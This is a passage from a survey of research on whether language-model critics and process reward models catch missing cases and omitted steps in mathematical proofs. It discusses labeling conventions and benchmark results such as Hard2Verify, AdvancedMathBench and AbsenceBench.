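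On Hard2Verify, GPT-5 flagged 93.67% of the flawed solutions, but when Pandit and colleagues asked it for the first wrong step, its answer matched the annotators' on only 62.66%. In some of those mismatches, GPT-5 surely did get the step wrong.

A simple remedy is to accept more than one step. For the questions that OpenAI used to check its labelers, researchers marked in advance "which steps are reasonable to label as incorrect", which allows for several. An answer key for the power equation could accept either step 1 or step 4. However, someone has to decide which steps are acceptable for each solution, and guessing succeeds more often. A critic that picks one of the four steps at random would be right half the time instead of a quarter.

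The choice of label also affects training. Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues reward a critic with

$$r=0.7\,R_c R_i+0.3\,V,$$

where R_c is the share of correct steps that the critic accepts, R_i is the share of incorrect steps that it flags, and V is 1 if its overall verdict is right and 0 otherwise. (This is the formula for flawed proofs.) Suppose we applied it to the power equation. If the official labels make step 1 the first error, all four steps count as incorrect. A critic that flags only step 4 then has R_i = 1/4, and R_c counts as 1 because there are no correct steps, so it earns 0.475 out of 1. If instead only step 4 is officially wrong and the critic flags all four, R_c is 0 and it earns 0.3. In both situations the critic may have noticed exactly the right omission, but training pushes it to copy the convention.

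### Hard2Verify's rules for missing cases

Pandit and colleagues explicitly instructed their annotators to count a missing case as a logical error. They acknowledged that, because the model never wrote it, "there is no concrete step to mark as incorrect".

If the main proof misses a case, labelers mark its last step, the conclusion, and write a justification. If the derivation of an intermediate result misses a case, they mark the step that states the result and every later step that depends on it.

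The power equation falls under the first rule, so the label goes on step 4. If the problem had asked for the sum of the squares of the solutions, the solver might have added a fifth step, "the sum is 1 + 16 + 25 = 42", when the correct sum is 55. Step 4 would then be an intermediate result, so annotators would mark both steps 4 and 5, even though the addition in step 5 is right.

The instructions illustrate the second rule with a proof about all real numbers that treats positive and negative numbers separately. In the positive case, the author proves the claim only for positive integers and ignores numbers such as 1/2. Annotators should mark the conclusion of the positive case, and everything that depends on it, as incorrect. The lines about positive integers can still be marked correct.

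The main proof in this example also misses a case, because zero is neither positive nor negative. The instructions don't mention this gap. It is another reason the last step is wrong, but that step already counts as wrong because it depends on the positive case, so the labels would be the same without the second omission. An author who repaired the positive case and relied on the labels alone would not learn that zero was still missing, so the written justification has to name each missing case.

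The dependence rule follows from a strict policy of not giving credit for correct work built on an error. If step 1 states that 1 + 1 = 3 and step 2 correctly adds 5 to get 8, both steps are incorrect. Annotators consequently have to trace which steps rely on which. Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues avoid this work by marking everything after the first error, at the cost of labeling some true, independent steps as incorrect. For the power equation, the three conventions give these results:

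| Reading of step 1 | First-error label | Incorrect steps under Hard2Verify's rules | Incorrect steps under LeanPRM's rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| literal "if" | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| "only if" | 1 | 1 and 4 | 1, 2, 3 and 4 |

Hard2Verify's rules help annotators who agree that a case is missing but don't think any line is false. They don't remove the ambiguity in step 1, because an annotator who considers that step false should still mark it.

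Counting incorrect steps also gives an omission very little weight. Hard2Verify has 780 incorrect steps in 158 flawed solutions, or about five per solution, because an early mistake makes many later steps incorrect. A case missing from the main proof makes only one step incorrect. Suppose such an omission were the only flaw in 30 of the 158 solutions. A critic that missed all 30 would miss 19% of the flawed solutions but less than 4% of the incorrect steps. Scoring whole solutions is a better way to find out whether a critic catches omissions.

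Under the last-step rule, solutions whose only incorrect step is the last one are a good place to start looking for omissions in an existing dataset, though this will also turn up mistakes in final calculations. This approach would be less reliable in ProcessBench, where many first errors occur in the early steps and annotators had no such rule.

Pandit and colleagues gave these rules to the human annotators but left them out of the critics' prompts. The prompt for judging every step defines a step as incorrect if its content is wrong, if it is inconsistent with the problem or earlier steps, or if it builds on an earlier error. A critic could follow this definition and still accept the last line of the proof about n³ − n, which is true and contradicts nothing. Annotators following their instructions would mark that line incorrect. At least some of the disagreement between critics and annotators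 on omissions could therefore come from their different instructions.

### Labels made by sampling continuations

Human labels are expensive, so developers often replace them with an automatic test. In *Math-Shepherd*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2023) define the quality of a step as its potential to lead to the correct answer. They measure this by cutting a solution off after the step, having a language model (the "completer") finish it several times, and comparing each final answer with the answer key. Under "hard estimation", the step is labeled good if at least one continuation reaches the right answer. Under "soft estimation", its label is the fraction of continuations that do. They used eight continuations per step and trained their process reward model on the hard labels, mainly because two labels were convenient for a standard language model.

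Consider the power equation cut off after step 3. Some continuations will add the case of base −1 and find all five solutions. If each one does so independently with probability p, the chance that at least one of eight succeeds is 1 − (1 − p)⁸. For p = 0.3 this is

$$1-0.7^8\approx 0.94.$$

Although 70% of continuations omit the case, step 3 almost always gets the label "good". Its soft label would be about 0.3 on average.

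| Share of continuations that restore the missing case | Chance that step 3 is "good" under hard estimation |
|---|---|
| 5% | 34% |
| 10% | 57% |
| 30% | 94% |
| 50% | 99.6% |

It is correct to call step 3 good, since the step is true and the solution can still be completed. But this label depends on the completer. A weak completer that never tries base −1 would make steps 1 to 3 all "bad", and a process reward model trained on those labels would learn to give correct algebra low scores. With a strong completer, the first three steps are good and only step 4, which commits the solver to a wrong answer, is likely to be bad. That agrees with Hard2Verify's rule for the main proof, but the model then has only one label from which to learn that a case was missing.

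Xie, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning*, compared hard-estimation labels from seven completers with human labels from PRM800K and found that the two agreed on only 61% to 67% of steps. One cause is that a capable completer can correct an earlier mistake and still reach the right answer, which makes the mistaken step look good. The researchers used another language model to find continuations that explicitly revise an earlier step, and stopped counting these as successes. Agreement rose to between 67% and 71%.

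This correction probably does little for omissions. A continuation that adds base −1 after step 3 doesn't revise anything, so it would still count as a success. A judge that reads step 1 as "only if" would not count it, because the new case would contradict that step. The ambiguity that divides human annotators can therefore also affect automatic labels.

Sampling fails altogether when an incomplete solution has the right answer. If a solver gives (2, 4) for xʸ = yˣ and never rules out other pairs, the answer matches the key, and even the last step is labeled good. A proof, such as the one about n³ − n, has no final answer to compare. *Verifiable Counterfactual Supervision for Process Reward Models* (2026) makes a related criticism, that sampling-based methods infer step quality indirectly from outcomes and give developers little control over the type and position of errors.

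### Alternatives to a step number

Annotators could instead label the whole solution as complete or incomplete. The two annotators of the power equation would then agree, whatever they thought of step 1. A whole-solution label also works for incomplete proofs in which no line is wrong. But the author doesn't learn what to fix from it, and a model trained on such labels has to infer where each solution failed. Lightman and colleagues compared both kinds of label on the same solutions, using a large process reward model in place of human labelers, and found that step labels produced clearly better reward models. The advantage may depend on the task. Uesato and colleagues found that on grade-school problems, models trained only on whether the final answer was right still made predictions that agreed well with step labels. Neither group studied omissions separately.

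Another option is a label of the form "missing after step k". For the power equation, this could be "missing after step 3: base −1 with an even exponent". This describes the error more accurately than a mark on step 4, because it doesn't suggest that a particular sentence needs correcting. But the solver could have treated base −1 after step 1, 2 or 3, so annotators may again choose different numbers. They could avoid this by always choosing the latest point where the missing text would fit. For a case missing from the main proof, that point is nearly always just before the conclusion, so k adds little. The number is more useful in a long proof with several intermediate results, where it shows which derivation is incomplete. Existing process reward models can't produce this label, because they score only the steps themselves.

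The most informative label lists everything the solution needed to cover but didn't. For the power equation, the list would have one entry, base −1 with an even exponent. For the toy proof in Hard2Verify's instructions, it would have two, the positive non-integers and zero, which the step labels can't separate. An expert has to work out what the solution needed to cover, and this depends on the method. A proof by cases that 3 divides n³ − n has to treat n = 3k + 2. Someone who instead factors the expression as (n − 1)n(n + 1) and observes that one of three consecutive integers is a multiple of 3 doesn't need that case. A fixed checklist for each problem would therefore penalize some valid solutions. Scoring is also harder, because a person or another model has to decide whether the critic and the annotator described the same missing case.

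| Label | For the power equation | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| First-error label | 4, or 1 on the other reading | careful annotators can disagree |
| Whole-solution label | incomplete | no indication of what to fix |
| Missing after step k | after step 3 | several values of k are defensible, and existing step scorers can't output it |
| List of unmet obligations | base −1 with an even exponent | expert time, and a judge to match descriptions |

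Combining these labels takes fairly little extra work. An annotator who has noticed a missing case already knows that the solution is incomplete and which case is missing, and can write both down in a sentence. The step number can follow a stated convention, such as Hard2Verify's, with any other defensible step listed beside it. For the power equation, the record would be "incomplete; base −1 with an even exponent; step 4, also accept step 1". An evaluator can use the first entry to calculate the catch rate, the second to check that the critic flagged the solution for the right reason, and the third to score location separately.

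## Evidence on critics and missing cases in mathematics

Researchers have tested many critics on flawed proofs, but they have nearly always counted all errors together. The evidence on omissions is limited to a few worked examples and some counts by error type, and those types rarely separate omissions from errors of commission. The overall results still matter, because a critic that accepts almost any flawed proof will also accept one with a missing case.

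### Critics that accept nearly every step

Hard2Verify contains 80 problems from recent olympiads and similar contests, including the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) and the Putnam, a contest for undergraduates. Pandit and colleagues had GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 solve them and kept 200 of the solutions. Annotators judged 1,080 of the 1,860 steps to be correct. Since 78.5% of the items are open-ended, a critic usually can't rely on recognizing the right final answer.

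The researchers then tested 23 critics and six process reward models. Every critic accepted at least 84% of the correct steps, but the share of incorrect steps they flagged ran from 10% to 79%. Here are six of them:

| Critic | Correct steps accepted | Incorrect steps flagged | Flawed solutions flagged | Balanced F1, first wrong step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 94.4% | 78.7% | 93.7% | 69.7 |
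| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 88.2% | 78.6% | 90.5% | 52.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 97.5% | 43.7% | 58.9% | 39.3 |
| Seed-OSS-36B | 97.0% | 36.5% | 47.5% | 45.2 |
| GPT-4.1 | 98.2% | 14.1% | 20.3% | 21.3 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 98.4% | 10.1% | 16.5% | 2.5 |

Llama-3.3-70B accepted nine out of ten incorrect steps. It will surely overlook missing cases, but it overlooks nearly all other errors too, so its results are no evidence that omissions are especially hard to detect. That evidence could only come from scoring the stronger critics separately on omissions, which Pandit and colleagues did not do.

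GPT-5 has a balanced F1 of 89.5 on whole solutions but only 69.7 on naming the first wrong step. Part of this gap comes from how the researchers asked the question. When they asked for a verdict on every step and took the first step marked incorrect as the answer, GPT-5 rose to 75.7 and Gemini 2.5 Pro rose from 52.5 to 62.8, but Seed-OSS-36B, an open model from ByteDance, fell from 45.2 to 33.6. Pandit and colleagues suggest that judging every step forces closer inspection, which helps only a critic that is good at judging steps. I would not count on the same gain for omissions, since inspecting a true line more closely doesn't reveal that another line is missing.

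They also report a result that they take as a sign that verifying is easier than solving, but it is weaker evidence than it appears. For each solution, they compared the share of steps the model got right with the share on which the same model, acting as critic, agreed with the annotators. The second share was usually higher. But a critic that accepts every step agrees with the annotators on exactly the correct ones, so the two shares would be equal on every solution even though the critic found no errors.

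### A proof that ignores the even branch

Pandit and colleagues read Seed-OSS-36B's verdicts on several IMO-level problems to see where critics and people disagree. The model repeatedly accepted partial arguments. Pandit and colleagues describe two of them, one of which is a clear example of a missing branch.

The problem, from the 2024 IMO shortlist, asks for all real numbers α such that, for every positive integer n, the sum

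$$\lfloor \alpha\rfloor+\lfloor 2\alpha\rfloor+\dots+\lfloor n\alpha\rfloor$$

is a multiple of n. (⌊x⌋ means x rounded down to an integer.) The answer is the even integers. A natural start is to write α = m + β, with m an integer and 0 ≤ β < 1, and try small n:

- For n = 2 the sum is 3m + ⌊2β⌋, which must be even. So β < 1/2 if m is even, and β ≥ 1/2 if m is odd.
- For n = 3 the sum is 6m + ⌊2β⌋ + ⌊3β⌋, which must be a multiple of 3. So β < 1/3 if m is even, and β ≥ 2/3 if m is odd.

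Two branches remain, one with m even and β < 1/3 and the other with m odd and β ≥ 2/3. The even integers are the β = 0 case of the first branch. A solver still has to rule out everything else in both branches.

Claude Sonnet 4 wrote in its solution that if α is not an even integer, then m is odd and β is at least 2/3. It then cited Weyl's equidistribution theorem, which describes how evenly the multiples of an irrational number spread out. Seed-OSS-36B marked the step correct, but the human annotators marked it incomplete because "the case analysis ignores the branch where m is even" and β lies strictly between 0 and 1/3. They also said the solution should have specified which estimate and which n it was taking from the theorem.

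The ignored branch is easy to prove. Let n be the first positive integer for which nβ ≥ 1. The earlier terms contribute only multiples of m, and the nth contributes a multiple of m plus 1, so the sum is m·n(n + 1)/2 + 1. Since m is even, m·n(n + 1)/2 is a multiple of n, and the sum leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by n. With α = 0.1, the first nine terms are 0 and the tenth is 1, so the sum is 1, which is not a multiple of 10. The solution's final answer was therefore right, and a grader who compared only answers would have missed the omitted branch.

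This omission was also one of the more visible kind, because besides skipping even m, the solution made a claim that α = 0.1 refutes. The number 0.1 is not an even integer, but it has m = 0 and passes the tests for n = 2 and n = 3. A critic could have caught the error by trying a single number, but Seed-OSS-36B missed it.

In the second example, from the 2023 shortlist, Gemini 2.5 Pro made a general claim about polynomials but proved it for only one input. An annotator wrote that "The equality holds only at one point", so the coefficients need not match. For example, x² and x are different polynomials that agree at x = 1. Seed-OSS-36B also accepted this step, without mentioning the jump from one input to the general claim.

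Pandit and colleagues chose these two examples to illustrate a pattern but do not report how often it occurred. Seed-OSS-36B accepted 83 of the 158 flawed solutions, so examples of almost any error would have been easy to find.

### The skipped number 19

*R-PRM* (She, Liu and colleagues, 2025) gives an example of process reward models failing to detect an omission. The problem defines an emirp as an integer whose digits, read backwards, form a prime number, and asks for the smallest two-digit prime that is not an emirp. The answer is 19, because 91 = 7 × 13.

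The solver checks the primes in order. In step 7, the solver notes that 19 is prime but never reverses it. In step 8, the solver goes straight to 23, finds that 32 is not prime, and correctly states that 23 is not an emirp. Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B, a process reward model, gave step 8 a score of 0.99. A second model of the same size, trained on PRM800K, gave it 0.86.

She and her colleagues built their own model, R-PRM, which writes an analysis of a step before judging it and averages over several such analyses. It gave step 8 a score of 0.05. Its written analysis correctly identifies the flaw, which is that the solver settled on 23 without properly checking for smaller primes.

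This is a single example, hand-picked for the paper. Across ProcessBench, Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B, which missed the skipped 19, had a higher average balanced F1 than R-PRM (73.5 versus 70.4). Writing out an analysis can expose an omission, but we can't tell from one example how often it does.

The same paper, by She and colleagues, reports results on PRMBench, a benchmark of solutions into which a language model inserted errors of known types. On missing prerequisites or conditions, GPT-4o scored 62.5, o1-mini 61.8, R-PRM 61.2 and Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B 57.6. All four scored higher, between 64.8 and 78.5, on the types that involve false, inconsistent or misleading content. Redundant and circular steps were mostly as hard as missing conditions or harder. These results are some evidence that missing conditions are harder to catch than plain falsehoods, though the gap is only a few points for some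 models and inserted errors may differ from natural ones.

### How often models leave something out

Whether any of this matters in practice depends on how common omissions are in the proofs that critics read. Guo, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Mathematical Proof as a Litmus Test*, tried to count. They gave 200 proof problems, from middle school to undergraduate level, to ten reasoning models of 2024 and 2025. Gemini 2.5 Pro then judged each proof and assigned every flawed one to one or more of ten error types, or to "others". By its count roughly 1,400 of the 2,000 proofs were flawed. Four of the types involve omissions:

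| Error type | What it covers | Average share of flawed proofs | Range across models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong division | cases that miss a possibility or overlap | 1% | 0–4% |
| Boundary neglect | ignored endpoints and edge cases | 7% | 2–12% |
| Hidden assumption | a theorem or operation used without establishing its conditions | 28% | 22–33% |
| Incomplete proof | an essential component left out, or an unfinished proof | 54% | 30–82% |

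The shares can't be added because flawed proofs had about two labels on average. The first and last rows lead to very different conclusions because they count different things as omissions. Models almost never leave a case untreated, but most flawed proofs lack some essential part.

I don't trust either number very far. A missing case is also a missing essential component, so the judge could reasonably have labeled it "incomplete proof" instead. Guo and colleagues even use the same proof to illustrate both types. The 54% is probably somewhat too high, since they found the judge overly strict. In the misjudgment they describe, it marked a proof incomplete for relying on a theorem that wasn't mentioned in the problem statement, though using it was allowed.

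The 1% figure may well be too low, because it comes from a critic, Gemini 2.5 Pro. If critics tend to overlook missing cases, they will undercount them. Gemini's verdicts on 240 proofs agreed strongly with human verdicts (a correlation of 0.88), but that check covered only whether each proof was right or wrong, not the type of error. Using GPT-5 as the judge produced a similar distribution of error types, which is reassuring only if the two models don't both tend to overlook missing cases.

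Guo and colleagues also tried having the models repair their own proofs. In one version, they addressed vague and incomplete arguments by telling the model to reason rigorously and to prove any non-trivial theorem it used. The share of correct proofs rose from 24.5% to 28% for one model, but fell from 21% to 20.5% for o4-mini and from 37% to 32.5% for DeepSeek-R1. A general request for rigor evidently does little when the model can't identify what is missing from its proof.

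A well-documented single case of this comes from the newsletter Lemmata, whose writer gave o3-mini-high, an OpenAI reasoning model, the first problem of the 2024 Putnam. It asks for which positive integers n there are positive integers a, b and c with

$$2a^n+3b^n=4c^n.$$

Only n = 1 works, for example with (1, 2, 2). For n ≥ 3 we can assume that a, b and c have no common factor and look at powers of 2. The number b must be even, since otherwise the left side is odd. Then a must be even, since 4 divides both 3bⁿ and 4cⁿ. Then 8 divides 2aⁿ and 3bⁿ, so c must be even, which is a contradiction.

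The last deduction fails at n = 2 because b² is only guaranteed to be a multiple of 4. That case needs a different argument, using remainders on division by 3 and 9. But o3-mini-high claimed that the argument with powers of 2 covers every n ≥ 2 and never treated n = 2 separately. When the writer posed the problem for n = 2 alone, the model found the correct argument, so it could solve the case but hadn't noticed that it needed separate treatment.

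The writer then gave the flawed proof to o3-mini-high in a fresh conversation to score as a contestant's work, and it awarded full marks in all four attempts. DeepSeek's R1 found the flaw in two of four. As with the claim about odd m in the IMO problem, the omission came with a false statement, here that c is even when n = 2. A line-by-line critic would have had even less to object to if the proof had simply stopped after n ≥ 3.

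The reverse test suggests that o3-mini-high may have been lenient with its own work. R1's own proof lacked a lot of detail, and R1 gave it near-perfect marks in all four attempts, while o3-mini-high objected every time. On Hard2Verify, too, Gemini 2.5 Pro caught a smaller share of the errors in its own solutions than in any other model's. But GPT-5 also caught the smallest share in Gemini's solutions, which suggests that Gemini's errors were partly harder to see. With four attempts per pairing, the newsletter's experiment can't separate leniency toward a model's own work from errors that are harder to see.

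### University-level proofs and newer critics

Benchmarks from 2026 use harder mathematics and newer models. In *QEDBench*, Gonzalez, Amiri Bavandpour and colleagues (2026) had five models write proofs for 272 problems at upper-undergraduate and early-graduate level, and 48 experts scored the proofs from 0 to 1. A proof passes if it scores 0.9 or more. A score of 0.9 means the proof is logically complete with minor gaps in the exposition, so a proof with harmless omissions can still pass.

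Seven language models then graded the same proofs, and several scored them higher than the experts did. Claude Opus 4.5's average scores were up to 0.18 higher, and Llama 4 Maverick's were up to 0.36 higher. Llama passed 90.2% of proofs, while the experts passed 67.7%. If both rates cover the same proofs, Llama failed 9.8% of them and the experts failed 32.3%, so Llama caught at most about 30% of the proofs the experts failed. These headline results are overall scores, which don't distinguish a missing case from a false lemma.

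QEDBench could in principle help test whether a critic can tell a harmless gap in a proof from a serious one. Models graded each proof under two rubrics. One was written for a specific course and checks for step-by-step derivations, and the other permits implicit steps if they are trivial to a specialist. A critic that can't distinguish the two kinds of gap should have trouble moving between the rubrics.

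The most detailed evidence comes from *AdvancedMathBench* (Kong, Wu and colleagues, July 2026). Half of the benchmark tests how well models write proofs. The best model, GPT-5.5 at its highest reasoning setting, succeeded on 64.5% of undergraduate problems and 48.9% of doctoral-exam problems, far below models' results on the USA Mathematical Olympiad as graded by MathArena, an evaluation platform. The other half tests how well critics judge 888 model-written proofs. The researchers chose to keep plausible proofs on which a weaker verifier had been unsure, so critics would probably catch a larger share of errors in ordinary proofs.

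The annotators read each proof to the end, even after finding an error. They separated fatal errors, which break the argument, from recoverable ones, such as notation slips. Reading the whole proof helps catch omissions, because an annotator who stops at a slip in step 2 won't notice that a case is missing later.

Kong and colleagues also checked whether a critic had the right reason. They gave another language model the experts' analysis and asked it to compare the critic's explanation with it, and its judgments matched human ones 96.7% of the time. (The Lemmata writer had tried the same idea on one proof. With the correct critique in hand, o3-mini-high gave R1's correct critique an average of 3.75 out of 4 and its own earlier one a flat 1.) The results for five critics are:

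| Critic | Valid proofs accepted | Flawed proofs rejected | Flawed proofs rejected for the right reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, highest setting | 78.9% | 73.3% | 55.1% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 78.1% | 70.6% | 55.8% |
| GLM-5.2 | 82.5% | 66.9% | 51.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 94.0% | 49.0% | 39.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 96.4% | 37.9% | 35.0% |

About a quarter of GPT-5.5's correct rejections were for reasons that did not match the experts'. This matters for evaluating whether critics find omissions, because the ordinary catch rate gives full credit to a critic that rejects an incomplete proof because of its notation, even if the critic never mentions the missing case.

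The models that accepted everything in Hard2Verify were mostly weak, but in this table Claude Opus 4.8 accepted 62% of the flawed proofs despite being among the best at writing proofs in the benchmark. Skill at proving seems to help models reject bad proofs. On a set of 31 doctoral-level problems, the rank correlation between the two abilities was 0.78 across eleven models and settings. But a critic's verdicts also depend on its threshold for objecting, which can be poorly set even in a model that knows the mathematics.

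### Which errors strong critics miss

Kong and colleagues categorized the flawed proofs that two critics wrongly accepted. This is the closest any of these benchmarks comes to counting missed omissions, but one category, "structural errors", includes both incomplete arguments and wrong references to earlier steps.

| Error in the accepted proof | GPT-5.5, highest setting | Intern-S2-Preview-35B |
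|---|---|---|
| Reasoning | 74 | 152 |
| Structural | 25 | 59 |
| Strategy | 11 | 34 |
| Assumption | 1 | 5 |
| Other | 1 | 1 |
| Total | 112 | 251 |

Structural errors make up 22% of GPT-5.5's misses and 24% of those of Intern-S2-Preview-35B, a smaller open model. Other omissions are probably in the "reasoning" row, since that category includes unjustified leaps. We can't calculate catch rates without the number of flawed proofs of each type, which isn't given, so we can only set a lower bound for GPT-5.5. If Intern-S2 accepted 59 proofs with structural errors, there were at least 59 of them, and if GPT-5.5 accepted 25, it caught at least 58%.

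Kong and colleagues point out that structural errors caused only 2 of GPT-5.5's 94 failures when it wrote proofs, but that it overlooked 25 structural errors as a critic. They conclude that a model that can avoid an error can't necessarily detect it in someone else's proof. That may be right, and the n = 2 example fits in a way, since the model could supply the missing argument there but didn't ask for it. But the critic was reading proofs by several models, some of which presumably leave arguments incomplete more often than GPT-5.5 does, so some of the difference would appear even if GPT-5.5 were equally good at both tasks.

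GPT-5.5 also rejected 95 valid proofs, 94 of them because it was too strict. The errors it reported were often equivalent formulations, harmless notation, or conventional omissions that any reader would fill in. The same critic accepted some incomplete arguments, and making it stricter would fix that problem but lead it to reject more valid proofs.

The critic they trained shows the same trade-off. They started from Intern-S2-Preview-35B and tested each version on 94 held-out proofs. Adding more expert-labeled difficult proofs, most of them flawed, raised the catch rate from 72.1% to 79.8% but lowered the share of valid proofs accepted from 66.1% to 56.8%. The researchers then had models repair flawed proofs using the experts' corrections and added about 1,200 of the repaired versions as sound examples. Acceptance of valid proofs rose to 81.4%, while the catch rate fell only to 77.0%. I think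 this worked because a repaired proof is nearly the same as the flawed one, so the critic has to learn what the repair changed instead of learning that difficult proofs are usually wrong.

The last improvement was to have the critic check each proof eight times and to accept the proof only if it passed every check. This raised the catch rate to 85.0% and lowered the acceptance rate by only two points. On Hard2Verify, by contrast, Pandit and colleagues found almost no gain from having gpt-oss-20B, a small open model from OpenAI, vote on each step up to 16 times. Letting it reason for longer helped much more, raising balanced F1 on steps from 59.7 to 70.9.

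The voting rule probably explains much of this difference, although the two experiments differ in other ways. Suppose each reading has a 0.3 probability of catching a missing case, independently of the others. The chance that at least one of eight readings catches it is about 0.94 (the same calculation as for Math-Shepherd's eight continuations), whereas the chance that a majority do is about 0.06. A majority vote therefore tends to discard objections that only a few readings raise. The unanimous rule keeps them but produces more false alarms. If each reading wrongly objects to a sound proof 5% of the time, eight independent readings reject it 34% of the time. Readings by one model are far from independent, so the unanimous rule would catch fewer missing cases and raise fewer false alarms than calculated here.

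### How much an overall score can reveal

None of these works reports what share of natural missing cases a critic catches. They differ in how close they come:

| Work | What it reports about omissions |
|---|---|
| Pandit and colleagues | overall scores and two examples |
| She and colleagues | one example, and a separate score for missing conditions in solutions with inserted errors |
| Guo and colleagues | separate counts, but of errors in models' own proofs, as labeled by a model |
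| Lemmata | one example, with four attempts per critic |
| Gonzalez and colleagues | overall scores in the main results |
| Kong and colleagues | counts of missed proofs by type, with incomplete arguments and wrong references in one category |

A very strong critic's overall score limits how poorly it can do on omissions. GPT-5 missed only 10 of the 158 flawed solutions in Hard2Verify. If 30% of the 158 were flawed only by an omission, as in LeanSide's sample of proofs, that would be about 47 solutions. Even if all ten misses were among them, GPT-5 would still have flagged 37 of the 47, or 79%, though not necessarily for the right reason. Seed-OSS-36B missed 83, so it could have missed all 47 with the same overall score.

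## Why missing content is harder to notice than wrong content

Benchmarks of natural proofs mix many kinds of error, so they can't show whether a critic that accepts an incomplete proof would have caught an equally serious false claim. A controlled experiment can test this by deleting something from some copies of a complete text (a planted omission) and adding or changing something in others. Three groups ran such experiments in 2025 and 2026, one with poems, number sequences and code, one with answer keys and one with clinical notes. In all three, models noticed wrong or extra content far more often than missing content. None of the three used mathematical proofs, which differ from the texts tested in important ways.

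### Comparing a copy with its original

The simplest experiment is *AbsenceBench* (Fu, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2025), which gave models an original document and a copy with about a tenth of its lines removed, and asked for exactly the missing lines. If the original runs 117, 121, 125, 129 and the copy runs 117, 125, 129, the right answer is 121. The 4,302 items were poems, number sequences and code changes from GitHub, and a short program could solve all of them in one pass.

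Each answer's F1 score combined the share of missing lines that the model listed with the share of its listed lines that were missing. The best of 14 models, Gemini 2.5 Flash with reasoning on, averaged 71.2. No model scored above 40 on the code changes.

For comparison, the researchers inserted foreign lines at the same rate and asked three of the models to find those. All three scored nearly 99.5 on poems and at least 86.2 on code changes. Their scores on deleted lines were much lower:

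| F1 on deleted lines | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | GPT-4.1-mini | Llama 4 Maverick |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poems | 73.5 | 30.2 | 32.8 |
| Poems, each gap marked | 87.4 | 50.4 | 60.7 |
| Code changes | 35.7 | 31.3 | 29.0 |
| Code changes, each gap marked | 64.9 | 46.8 | 46.8 |

On average, scores were 56.9% lower on deletions than on insertions, apparently meaning percentage points. Some of that gap is probably due to the choice of insertions, which were lines from Harry Potter books that a reader could pick out of a poem or a block of code without seeing the original. Inserting lines by the same poet would have made a fairer comparison. The inserted lines don't affect the low scores on deletions.

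Fu and colleagues suggest that the cause is attention, which is how the transformer networks behind these models take in information from their input. At each position, the network forms a query, compares it with the key of every position it can attend to, and draws mainly on the positions whose keys match best. A query can match the keys of an inserted line, but a deleted line leaves no keys to match.

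To test this, they put a marker reading "missing line" wherever they had deleted something. The marked rows of the table show an average gain of 41.9% over the unmarked scores across all three kinds of document. That fits the hypothesis, but it also has a simpler possible explanation. The markers show where the gaps are and how many there are, so the model only has to find the preceding line in the original and copy out the next one. That would be an easier task for any reader, whether or not it uses attention.

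A model can still find deletions by searching the copy for each line of the original and noting which searches fail. But letting Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude 3.7 Sonnet reason before answering improved their scores by only 7.9% on average. It also used about 8,000 extra tokens (the word fragments that models read and write) per item, more than the two documents' combined average of 5,000.

Models also did worse when fewer lines were missing. This is discouraging for proofs, where typically only one case is missing. Part of the effect may come from the metric. A model that finds the single missing line and wrongly lists one more scores 67, while a model that finds ten missing lines and makes the same mistake scores 95.

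The newest of these models date from spring 2025, and later ones would presumably score higher. Fu and colleagues also note that they tested only literal deletions and gave the models the original text, and that omissions are probably harder to find in real situations where there is no original. A critic of a mathematical solution has no original to compare it with.

### Reviewing an answer key with an entry missing

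Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Judging Is Not Enumerating*, tested reviewers who had a rule to check against instead of an original. They studied models that write answer keys, which other systems use to decide what counts as correct. An answer key can be wrong because it includes something that doesn't belong (an over-inclusion) or leaves out something that belongs.

Suppose the task is to find every word with a double letter in a list that contains "apple", "river", "letter" and "coffee". If the answer key includes "river", a reviewer can reject it by looking at that entry alone. If the key has only "apple" and "letter", both entries are right, and the reviewer can discover that "coffee" is missing only by searching the list again, which is the same task that whoever wrote the key got wrong.

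When the researchers planted both kinds of error, models detected over-inclusions six to seven times as often as omissions. Models also object to keys with nothing wrong in them, so these raw rates include false alarms. With the false alarms on clean keys subtracted, planting an over-inclusion raised detection by 0.30 (95% interval 0.22 to 0.40) and planting an omission raised it by 0.09 (−0.01 to 0.20), roughly a threefold gap. The interval for omissions includes zero, so the models may not have been detecting them at all. The corrected figures apply to one way of running the review, on two of the four kinds of task.

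The same paper measures a related gap between judging and listing. Models were given a short list of words and a rule, and either judged each word separately or listed every word that fits. As the Qwen2.5 models grew from 3 billion to 72 billion parameters, their F1 rose from 0.60 to 0.77 for judging and from 0.26 to 0.48 for listing, so the gap narrowed from 0.34 to 0.29. When the same models wrote the rule as a small program, the programs scored about 0.99. The models could express the rule accurately, but they did badly at listing everything it covers in one go, without looking back over the candidates they had passed.

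Those models answered without reasoning first. When GPT-5.1 reasoned before answering, its gap between judging and listing fell from 0.259 to 0.008, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. Chen and colleagues limit this result to tasks with a compact rule. They also had models write test suites for programs, which required working out the correct behavior from prose and examples. Reasoning cut an Opus model's gap on that task from 0.274 to 0.096 but didn't help GPT-5.1. Because the finding is about writing lists, it doesn't directly show that reasoning helps a model spot a gap in someone else's list, although a reviewer who can write the full list can compare the two.

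If reviewers can remove wrong entries but can't see missing ones, each round of review makes omissions a larger share of the remaining errors. Chen and colleagues report this pattern in a deployed system with 43,227 scored items, where omissions in the answer keys outnumbered other errors ten to one. That ratio is rough because it relies on a model's judgments.

### Clinical notes with one fact removed

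The experiment closest to a critic's ordinary work comes from medicine. Some clinics use AI systems that listen to a consultation and draft the note. A second model then checks the note against the transcript and flags problems. In *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) measured whether such critics notice when the note omits a fact.

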